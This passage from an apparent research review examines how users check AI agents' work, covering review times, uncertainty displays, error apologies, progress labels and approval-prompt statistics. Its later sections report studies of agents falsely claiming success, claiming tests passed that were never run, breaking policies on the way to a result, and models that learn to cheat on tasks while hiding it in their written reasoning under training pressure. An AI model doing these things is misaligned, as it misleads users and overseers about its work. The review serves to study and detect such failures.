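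Participants in the second Microsoft study also took about 135 seconds longer per task with the requirements and assumptions than with the flowchart. If the advantage over the flowchart was real, people caught 26 more of every 100 wrong answers. With one answer in ten wrong, a user would then catch one additional error in about 38 reviews, which together would take nearly an hour and a half longer. Participants were thinking aloud, which probably inflated the times, but an error would still have to be fairly serious to justify the extra time.

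The redesigned interface in the third study seems to have saved time only on wrong answers. People took about as long to accept right answers with the redesign (211 seconds) as with the ordinary trace (208). If nine answers in ten were right, the average saving would fall from 12 seconds to about one. HANSEL's saving of more than half a minute looks more useful, although its researchers do not report separate times for right and wrong answers.

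The verification-cost account can be applied to these review times using the earlier breakfast example, in which a wrong order wasted two hours and shopping by hand took 30 minutes. A user who catches 13 of 24 errors, as participants in the third study did, should spend at most about five minutes on a check if the agent is right 90% of the time, so a 221-second review is within the limit. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the limit drops to 29 seconds, and a 221-second review makes sense only if a mistake would waste more than 11 hours.

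Outside the laboratory, people seem to skip full reviews. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead. In experiments, participants missed about a third to a half of the errors even when researchers asked them to check the agent's work and gave them one of the better displays. Users who only glance at a finished task will probably miss more.

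## Experiments on error messages and signs of uncertainty

Reviewers would miss fewer errors if the screen showed them where to look. Software can display an error message when it detects a failure, and an agent can express doubt when it detects only a possible one. People respond to both signals, so how much the signals help depends heavily on whether they appear where the errors are.

### Silent defects and visible failures

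For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Interviewees checked the AI's output less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when it had been right several times. Some did this deliberately, but others noticed only afterwards. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

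The researchers then had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, silently flawed in two and visibly flawed in two. Participants had to run automated checks and could hand over the code only once it passed. Silently flawed code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Visibly flawed code failed them, and a comment explained the problem.

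Participants readily noticed the visible failures because a failed check stopped them from finishing. But they repaired only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they did not repair, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had repaired the defect and 4.12 when they had not.

Time on task differed more. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. When they repaired the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements were not a reliable sign of effective checking, because some differences across the whole group disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared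 the same person's successes and misses. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successes from misses.

Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Someone who delegates a lot of code may learn to use an agent without learning to find its mistakes.

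A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that one success can make people less careful again.

### What a passed check tells the user

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. They produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 tasks, and misread it in five of those.

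In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would seem relevant but not reveal the error, whereas one with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Although the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, one participant said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Every participant had the same kind of checks, so the experiment cannot show how carefully people would have reviewed the solutions without the checks.

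A check can make users less careful and still be worthwhile. Suppose people would find 50% of defects without a check, but only 39% of the remaining defects once a check has passed. If the check itself exposes a share *k* of all defects, users are better off with it when

*k* + 0.39(1 − *k*) > 0.50,

which means that *k* must be above about 18%. A check that tests the wrong things could fall below that limit and leave users worse off.

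Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces show what a passed check establishes and which requirements remain untested. For the breakfast order, the message might be "Payment accepted and delivery confirmed; ingredients not checked". Unlike a tick on a requirement checklist, this message would show the user what still needs checking. The researchers have not tested such messages.

Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the second round. They then repaired 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice may explain part of the gain, but telling people what they missed may help them more than a general reminder to be careful.

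### Explanations and sources

When no check has failed, users may look for clues in the agent's answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with answers from a fictional AI. Half of the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The *d′* values here come from the pooled acceptance rates.

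| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers probably looked more plausible.

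As in earlier studies, explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of cases. The links led to real and generally accurate pages, so these results may not apply to an agent that cites pages it has misread.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. With only three such questions, other differences between these questions and the rest could also explain the result, but it resembles Palod and colleagues' finding that muddled reasoning can act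 as a warning.

### Doubt expressed in words

An agent can also state its doubt directly. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Participants who saw expressions of uncertainty, particularly in the first person, relied less on wrong answers to medical questions and gave more accurate answers themselves.

A later experiment shows how much it matters where such doubts are placed. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded conversations in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. Only one group could see the AI's board. Participants decided whether to accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

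| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 0.61 |
| Description, with doubts only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 0.98 |
| Description, with doubts based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Usual message and the board | 65% | 30% | 0.90 |

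The usual message often repeated the person's instruction, and participants could not tell correct moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped them reject wrong moves without making them reject more correct ones. An agent could be similarly precise by reporting "bought white miso with bonito extract" instead of "bought the miso", although this helps only if the user knows what bonito is.

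Well-placed doubts helped further, but the researchers placed them using the correct answers, which a real agent would not have. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the doubts fell on wrong moves. This was hardly better than chance, because about 64% of all moves were wrong. When these doubts fell on correct moves, people accepted 49% of the moves, compared with 87% when the same moves were shown without doubts.

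False alarms would be more common with a capable agent. In Poelitz and colleagues' tests of three models, a rule that flagged above-average uncertainty would have caught 57–68% of wrong moves and flagged 41–48% of right ones. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its steps right and flags 60% of its wrong steps and 45% of its right ones as uncertain. Only about one flag in 15 would mark an error, and users would soon have reason to ignore the flags.

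The models were also poor at recognising when similar pieces made the task harder. Their uncertainty rose when instructions were vague, but when the board contained several similar pieces, they tended to pick one with nearly the same confidence, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. An agent choosing between two almost identical jars of miso might likewise pick the wrong one without expressing any doubt.

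### Numbers, highlights and disclaimers

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared more detailed displays of uncertainty. 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with an AI that was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, scores for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on words the model had been less certain to choose.

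Highlighting words increased agreement with the AI. People accepted 89% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% without highlighting. Someone who sees a few red words may assume the rest is reliable, though the study did not test this explanation.

Scores for reasoning steps had almost no effect on agreement, but they reduced how often participants checked outside sources. Participants clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. They seem to have examined the AI's account of its doubts instead of looking for outside evidence. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. The scores came from ordinary methods that often produce overconfident scores, so better estimates might have helped more.

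Highlighting unlikely words can flag correct words and miss wrong ones. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), a study with 30 programmers, highlighting the code that a model was least likely to generate was no better than highlighting nothing.

A simpler option is to attach the same warning to every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer, word highlighting, and advice that implied the answer without stating it, with 400 participants. They answered law school admission questions and estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then with advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of reliance on good advice to reliance on bad advice, and only on the admission questions.

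Each person answered only two questions of each type, and the researchers expected the benefit to fade with repetition. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites their experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

### Doubt about facts, plans and consequences

These experiments mostly concern doubt about whether an answer or a choice of object is right. An agent can also be unsure whether its plan will work or what an action will lead to. The user needs to respond differently in each case:

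- "I could not find the ingredients of this miso" is doubt about a fact, and the user can look at the label.
- "Ordering from two shops may not get everything here by Saturday" is doubt about the plan, and the user can choose another shop or a simpler menu.
- "I do not know whether the shop accepts cancellations" is doubt about a consequence, and the user can settle it before paying.

A general confidence score of 80% would not tell the user which of these to do.

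An agent may be unsure of a fact because it found no evidence for it or because it found evidence against it. The user should look for an ingredient list if the agent found none, but reject the product if the agent found a list containing bonito. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' interface marked claims without support and separately showed relevant claims that the answer had omitted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface marked unknown and contradicted requirements differently. Both teams tested these marks together with other features, so their experiments do not show whether distinguishing "not found" from "contradicted" improves decisions.

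The same problem grows as the work gets longer. *U-Lens* (2026), which studies uncertainty in long AI answers, points out that users must still decide which doubts deserve attention. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) notes that an agent's uncertainty can also accumulate with each decision. A user could then miss the doubt about fish among ten minor ones about delivery times.

Agents can be very bad at predicting whether a whole task will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. At that success rate, a constant forecast of 77% would have a Brier score of 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Calibration was best when the researchers asked the model to look for bugs.

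Forecasts made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. If this holds up, an agent's estimate may be more useful next to the plan than in the completion report. Another option is to show how often the agent has succeeded on similar tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether measured success rates calibrate trust better than an agent's stated confidence.

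Researchers have given the least attention in these experiments to an agent's doubt about consequences. Hossain and colleagues, for example, have not tested how users respond to a statement such as "I cannot tell where this data came from".

### Signals from a model's internal activity

All these displays depend on what a model writes or how likely its words were. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) instead showed users measurements of a chatbot's internal activity, to help them notice when its behaviour drifted during a conversation.

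The researchers measured six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user). For each trait, they prompted the model to behave in opposite ways and took the average difference in its internal activity. This difference is a list of numbers, or vector, *v*. If *a* is the activity just before a reply, the trait's score is

*s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖².

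The score measures how far the current activity points in the direction of the trait. The researchers then rescaled it so that users could compare the traits.

In the experiment, 246 people had two ten-minute conversations with a chatbot. Nobody saw the scores during the first conversation. In the second, one group saw no scores, and another saw a chart of the scores at the start. A third group saw a chart that updated after each message, along with a history and alerts about the largest change. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly the chatbot had shown each trait.

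People who saw either chart gave ratings closer to the average scores than people who saw no chart did (standardised effect −0.36). Ratings were closer with the updating chart than with the fixed one (−0.32). Only people without a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot.

The main problem is that the researchers measured users' errors against the same kind of scores that the charts displayed, so the updating chart gave users much of the information they needed to match the average. Karny and colleagues correctly argue that users still had to combine the scores over the whole conversation, but this does not show that users judged the chatbot's behaviour more accurately.

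One participant ignored the chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative throughout, so the rating counted as a large error. But the replies did read as supportive, and it is not obvious that the participant should have believed the chart instead.

The researchers validated the scores separately. When they prompted the model to show a trait at levels from 1 to 10, the scores followed the requested levels closely, with *R*² of at least 0.90. But messages designed to make the ordinary assistant more sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.66 for empathy. Sycophancy is probably more relevant than empathy for an agent that reports on its own work.

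The results apply to agents only to a limited extent. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose internal activity the researchers could access, and it did not carry out tasks. Users had the chart in front of them, whereas people who delegate a long task often leave. An agent can also overlook the bonito while being honest and polite, so the mistake would not necessarily change any of the six traits.

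Karny and colleagues propose a similar dashboard for monitoring agents for deception or other unsafe behaviour. To test whether it helps, researchers would need to plant harmful actions in some runs, count how often users stopped them, and count false alarms separately. For users who are away, an alert that paused the agent would also work better than a chart.

### Admitting an error and recovering trust

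Once an error is discovered, the agent can admit it, apologise, explain what happened, fix it or offer to undo the action. Most experiments on these responses involve robots or chatbots, and they more often measure whether trust recovers than whether it should.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of robot failures, reviews earlier work in which an explanation combined with an apology was among the most effective responses. Detailed explanations restored trust better than general acknowledgements. Robots that corrected their mistakes without asking restored more trust than those that waited for permission or did nothing.

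That last result may not apply to an agent whose correction has consequences of its own. A robot that picks up the right object after dropping the wrong one has fixed the problem, but an agent that sends a second email to correct the first may make things worse. Oh and colleagues also found that people lost trust in an agent that skipped an approval they had asked for, even when the result was correct.

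*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the mistake, but they did not agree on a suitable apology for invented information. The study measured preferences and had no version without an apology.

Attempts to repair trust often succeed only partly. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with repeated violations in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to restore trust to its original level. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate, and a broken promise lowers trust more sharply than simpler responses do.

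It can be reasonable for trust to recover slowly after a mistake. Suppose a user estimates an agent's reliability from its record, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that a short record does not lead to certainty. After 20 correct orders, the estimate is 21/22, or about 95%. One mistake lowers it to 21/23, or about 91%, and the agent then needs 21 more correct orders to bring it back to 21/22. An apology does not change the estimate, and later correct orders raise it only if the user checks them.

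A true explanation can justify a faster recovery of trust if it gives the user evidence that the cause of the error is gone. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a delivery robot explained in one message that a smudge on its cameras had caused the mistake and that a staff member had cleaned the lens, a repair that someone could verify. In another message, the robot only apologised and promised that the mistake would not happen again.

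But an explanation can restore trust without being true. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment in which blaming external factors was the most effective explanation. Telling users that the shop's website was at fault might therefore restore trust even when the agent had misread the label.

Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust would fit this problem well. Two groups could see their agents make the same error and give the same apology, but only one group's agent would actually be repaired. If trust recovered equally in both groups after people had seen more of the agents' work, the recovery would be due more to the apology than to the repair.

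An undo button reduces the harm from an agent's mistakes but not their frequency. In the earlier breakfast example, the agent was wrong 10% of the time, and a user who never checked lost an average of 12 minutes per order. If an undo reduced the loss from each mistake from two hours to 20 minutes, the average would fall to two minutes. The user would have good reason to rely on the agent more, but no reason to think it more accurate. With a silent defect such as the bonito, the undo helps only if the user finds the mistake while the order can still be cancelled.

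## Tests of whether agents' own accounts are accurate

An undo button or a trace is useful only if the user has a reason to use it, and that reason often has to come from the agent's own report. If an agent ordering breakfast reports that every ingredient is vegetarian, a user who reads the report closely and believes it will leave the order alone, even if the report is wrong.

This user's trust in the ingredients is unwarranted, because the word "vegetarian" would appear in the report whether or not the agent had read the labels. The user would still count as well informed by the usual standards for displays, since the report may cover all three levels of Chen and colleagues' transparency model and the user could pass a comprehension test on it.

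Designers of earlier automation chose what each display would measure. A fuel gauge can break, but its reading normally depends on how much fuel is in the tank. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* points out that theories of trust in automation, including Lee and See's, did not need to cover systems that write their own accounts. Several 2026 studies have compared agents' accounts with independent records.

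### False reports of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The test scores each run by the final state of the system, regardless of what the agent told the customer. Advani calls a run a false success when the agent reports an action, such as a $686 refund, that the records show did not happen.

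Advani sorted the failed runs by phrases in the agent's last message, such as "successfully" or "I cannot". A manual check of 200 messages agreed with this sorting 91.5% of the time. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts and assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of success.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 22% | 22% | 11% |
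| Failed runs in which the agent claimed success | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Failed runs in which the agent admitted failure or handed over | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Claims of success that were false | 11% | 12% | 0.4% |

The reports were informative but sometimes false. When an airline customer heard that the job was done, there was still an 11% chance that it had failed, compared with 22% without the report.

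Some of these messages may have been partly true. The score covers the whole task, so an agent could correctly report a cancelled booking and still fail because it missed another part of the request.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could operate the phone and see whether a repair had worked. Advani suggests this independent check is why false successes were so rare there, but only one of the three settings had it, and the tasks differed in other ways.

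False success was more common in AppWorld, a test with simulated email, payment and shopping apps, where agents reported success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (76%). These agents used older models such as GPT-4o. Advani left out runs with no final report and agent designs that always reported success.

In Advani's tests, a second AI model was a weak check on such reports. Advani tried five models as judges and measured how often each found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and no judge did better than 65% on τ²-bench, even with the full task specification. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, 65% corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.54. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages.

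A simple program that counted words and phrases reached 83% (a *d′* of about 1.35) on tasks it had not seen. It had learned from labelled runs of the same test, so a company would need labelled examples of its own agents' failures to build a similar program.

### Progress reports during a task

Users also rely on status messages while they wait. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether models could report the stage a task had reached. They added one instruction to τ²-bench, which was to end every message to the customer with one of four labels:

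- The agent still needs information.
- It is ready to act, but nothing has changed yet.
- Something has changed, but the task is unfinished.
- The task is complete.

The researchers determined the right label before looking at the model's answer. They replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the simulated system and read the system's state. The state was the same under the first two labels, so they accepted either one when the agent had not yet acted.

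Eleven models did all the telecom tasks. Four of them included the label at no more than 10% of the required points. The table shows how often the other seven gave the right label. The part-way figures for Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6 are calculated from published counts that omit a few reports.

| Model | Before acting | Part-way through | Task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
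| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 16% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 54% | 93% |

Most of these models were least accurate in the middle of the task, when a progress display matters most. They usually named a stage that had already passed. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong labels were out of date in this way, and the other 10–18% marked the task as complete too early. This means that even GPT-4.1, which was wrong at 94% of mid-task points, falsely claimed completion at no more than about one in six of them.

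An out-of-date label can still mislead a user. If the screen shows "ready to order" after the agent has paid the first shop, the user may think they can change the menu at no cost.

GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes part-way through tasks but often failed to report that a finished task was complete. It never reported completion in the 18 cases where it had handed the customer to a human, or in the 42 others where the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was solved. It correctly reported completion in 65 of the remaining 75 cases. The model may have taken "complete" to mean that the customer was satisfied, which is reasonable but differs from the test's definition. Claude Opus 5, which did most of the tasks, showed a similar pattern, with 95% correct part-way through and 64% at the end.

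The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not include a penalty for incorrect formatting. Both models wrapped some or all of their replies in extra code, and under a strict reading of the instruction, GPT-6 Astra would score zero at every stage. A real interface that required the exact format would have had no progress to show.

Conversations in τ²-bench differ between models, so Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 short scenarios that put every model at the same point in a task. In one, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants, and the model must report its progress after the meeting has been moved. Six of the seven models in the main comparison were 29 to 89 percentage points less reliable during the task than at the end. In these scenarios, they more often left out the report or went straight to the next action than reported the wrong stage. Reminding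 them of the instruction helped only a little.

### Unfinished work assigned to another system

Wang and colleagues then tested whether models' reports would change even when their progress stayed the same. They stopped nine models when the first step was done and the second was not. In one version, the model was still responsible for the second step and had the tool for it. In the other, the model no longer had the tool, and a note stated that another system would handle the step.

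The user's task was equally unfinished in both versions, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% of responses in the first to 64.4% in the second, and they rose for all nine models. This was partly because the models reported more often, in 76% of responses instead of 31%. The share of reports that falsely declared completion also rose, from about a fifth to 85%.

A follow-up with eight models varied the tool and the responsibility separately. Both changes led to more reports and more false claims of completion. Removing the tool also led most models to produce more reports that named the right stage.

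The models may have meant, perhaps correctly, that they had nothing left to do themselves, but a user wants to know whether the whole errand is done. Suppose the breakfast agent buys the rice and passes the miso order to the shop's ordering system. If that system had not yet placed the order, a report of "completed" would be false for the user. A display could avoid the ambiguity by showing "rice bought; miso order passed on, not confirmed".

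When the researchers asked six models directly about the stage of a task that the models had wrongly called complete, all 820 answers repeated the error. A user who asks "Are you sure it's finished?" after a doubtful report may therefore get a second false answer and become more confident. When a model had left out its report instead, 98% of answers were correct, although the right answer was the same in every one of those cases.

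### Plans and reports in real coding sessions

The tests so far used simulated customers and apps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. Each session could leave a plan and a final report, both written by the agent, and a log of tool calls recorded by the software around it. The logs contained 355,942 actions.

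The researchers sorted planned, logged and reported actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They could compare a plan with a log in 2,646 sessions. On average, agents did not carry out 27.7% of the steps they had planned. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards if it had departed from its plan, so departures were not a sign of bad work.

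The 27.7% is a rough estimate. A language model extracted the plans, and in a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the agent's text. On the other hand, the action types are so broad that an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another could appear to have followed its plan.

The final reports mentioned about one action in eleven, mostly because the reports were short. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action, so such a report could cover no more than 7% of the log. Users would not want a report that listed every file the agent opened, so it would be more useful to know whether reports leave out the actions that matter. The logs included 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as deleting a folder, but the study does not give the share of these that the reports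 mentioned.

The researchers also asked whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. They measured how much of the report's sequence of actions appears, in the same order, in the plan and in the log:

drift = (share of the report found in the plan) − (share of the report found in the log)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits it. If it reports that it edited and tested the file, both claims match the plan but only one matches the log, so the drift is 0.5.

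The median drift was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But drift tended to be higher when the agent had departed further from its plan (correlation 0.55). The researchers conclude that reports lean back towards abandoned plans.

Part of this correlation follows from the formula. Drift can be positive only when the agent has departed from the plan, because a log that contains every planned step in order also contains anything the report shares with the plan. Repeating the calculation with reports taken from other sessions would show how much of the correlation is due to what agents write.

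One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched through the test files but never run them. The claim might have been true, but the agent had no evidence for it in that session. Another agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code) when its log showed only that it had inspected an earlier test run and read some files.

The researchers cannot give a reliable rate for such claims because the AI model they used to check them was too lenient. In a sample of 99 harder cases, the model accepted 29 of the 36 claims that a person found support for in the log, but also 37 of the 63 that the person did not. Its ability to tell the two kinds of claim apart (*d′* of about 0.64) was nearly as poor as that of the judges in Advani's study, even though the model was given the log.

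### Written reasoning

An agent's report describes what it did, and its reasoning text is meant to show why. Researchers often test reasoning text by adding a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting an answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases. In a 2026 study of 12 open-weight models, faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's training than on its size.

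These percentages do not measure how often an agent's reasoning is false in ordinary use. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of open-weight models, distinguishes admitting to a planted hint from reasoning faithfully in general. It also cites earlier work that found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints.

Training can make a model's account of its own behavior less accurate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about cheating on the task became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cases in which the model cheated without mentioning it rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the pressure,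 mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

If cheating increased in proportion to the signs of it, there were 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126, so the cases it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the admissions would have concluded that cheating had fallen slightly.

Unfaithful reasoning can also arise even when training doesn't penalise models for mentioning shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training models on tasks where they could cheat. When the researchers added a common penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour, the model learned to cheat while writing as if it were solving the problem. A user who read that text would see a sensible approach, and seeing one persuaded many participants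 in the Microsoft experiments to accept wrong answers.

Reasoning text is still worth keeping. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that an AI monitor caught cheating on coding tasks far better when it read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. An admission in the text is therefore a strong reason to investigate, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Users have little published information about how far to trust a particular model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports.

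### Narrative, log and evidence

An interface can take its information from the agent's own account, from a log that other software records, or from evidence of the outcome, such as a test result, a comparison of files before and after, or a shop's confirmation page. The table applies these three sources to the breakfast order.

| Source | What it might show | Can the user check it without trusting the agent? | What it can miss |
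|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's narrative | "All ingredients are vegetarian" | No, it needs another source | Anything the agent overlooked, left out or got wrong |
| Recorded log | The agent added miso and paid, but never opened the ingredient list | Mostly, if the agent cannot edit the log | Why the agent acted, and whether each action worked |
| Evidence of the result | The shop's confirmation, with the items and the total | Yes, if it comes directly from the shop | Anything the evidence does not cover, and how the agent got there |

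The narrative is the easiest of the three to read, but it is also the hardest to check. It is often the only place where an agent can explain a choice, state an assumption or admit that it could not find something. Advani's airline agents admitted failure or handed over in 38% of failed runs, and those messages would immediately tell a customer that the job was not done.

A log is better for testing claims about actions. If an agent reports that it ran the tests and the log contains no test run, the user has reason to doubt it. Hossain and colleagues used a log this way for their approval screen. But a log entry for a payment request does not prove that the payment went through, and a log with 59 entries takes time to read.

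The labels in a log can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues examined the code of OpenHands, a system for running coding agents. If the model sends a message without calling a tool, the software records the run as "finished", which it defines as having completed the task. An agent that stops halfway to describe a problem could get the same label. In 13 of the 17 agent frameworks the researchers surveyed, the work normally ends when the model signals that it should. A "finished" status may therefore be the agent's own claim, even when ordinary software displays it.

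Evidence of the result is the most direct check on an agent's account, provided that the agent did not produce the evidence. A passing test means little if the agent wrote the test to fit its own code, and an agent can choose a screenshot that leaves out the problem. The evidence must also cover the right requirement. The shop's confirmation can show that the miso will arrive on Saturday, but not that it contains no fish. Similarly, the silently flawed code in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed its checks.

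An agent can also break rules on the way to a correct result. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues in which 27–78% of the runs that a test had scored as successful broke a rule, for example by skipping a required policy check. If an agent read private messages to get its result, a user might learn this from a log but not from the result alone.

The sources are therefore most useful when read side by side. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* suggests linking each claim about an action to its log entry and each claim about an outcome to the step that verified it. An interface could then mark "all tests pass" as unverified if the agent ran no tests. For the breakfast order, it could mark any product whose ingredient list the agent never opened.

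Neither that study nor the one by Wang and colleagues tested a display on users, so it is unclear whether people would notice such marks or act on them. The green ticks in the Microsoft experiment were misleading, so a "verified" mark should depend on the log or the shop's page, not on a model's reading of the agent's report.

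## Records from agents in everyday use

A company can count every time users approve or interrupt its agent in everyday use, but it seldom knows which of the approved actions were harmful. In an experiment, researchers know which proposals a participant should refuse because they planted the harmful ones themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, has published detailed counts of approvals and interruptions, along with its own interpretation of them.

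### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reviewing each one.

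The rate alone does not show whether that is true. If *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, and *H* and *F* are again the approval rates for harmless and harmful requests, then

approval rate = (1 − *b*)*H* + *bF*.

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. A careful user who approves 98% of the harmless requests and none of the harmful ones has an approval rate of 97%, the same as a user who never reads the prompts and presses "no" 3% of the time for unrelated reasons. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous. Users may have become more tired, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or different people may have been using it.

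The figure also leaves out everyone who has stopped seeing prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions that can run almost any program). A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. The remaining prompts therefore go disproportionately to people who have chosen to keep them, who may be more careful than average.

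Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more, and they probably do. But a plan contains many choices that a developer might want to change for reasons unrelated to safety, and the rejection rate does not show whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones. In He and colleagues' experiment, people trusted good and flawed plans about equally often.

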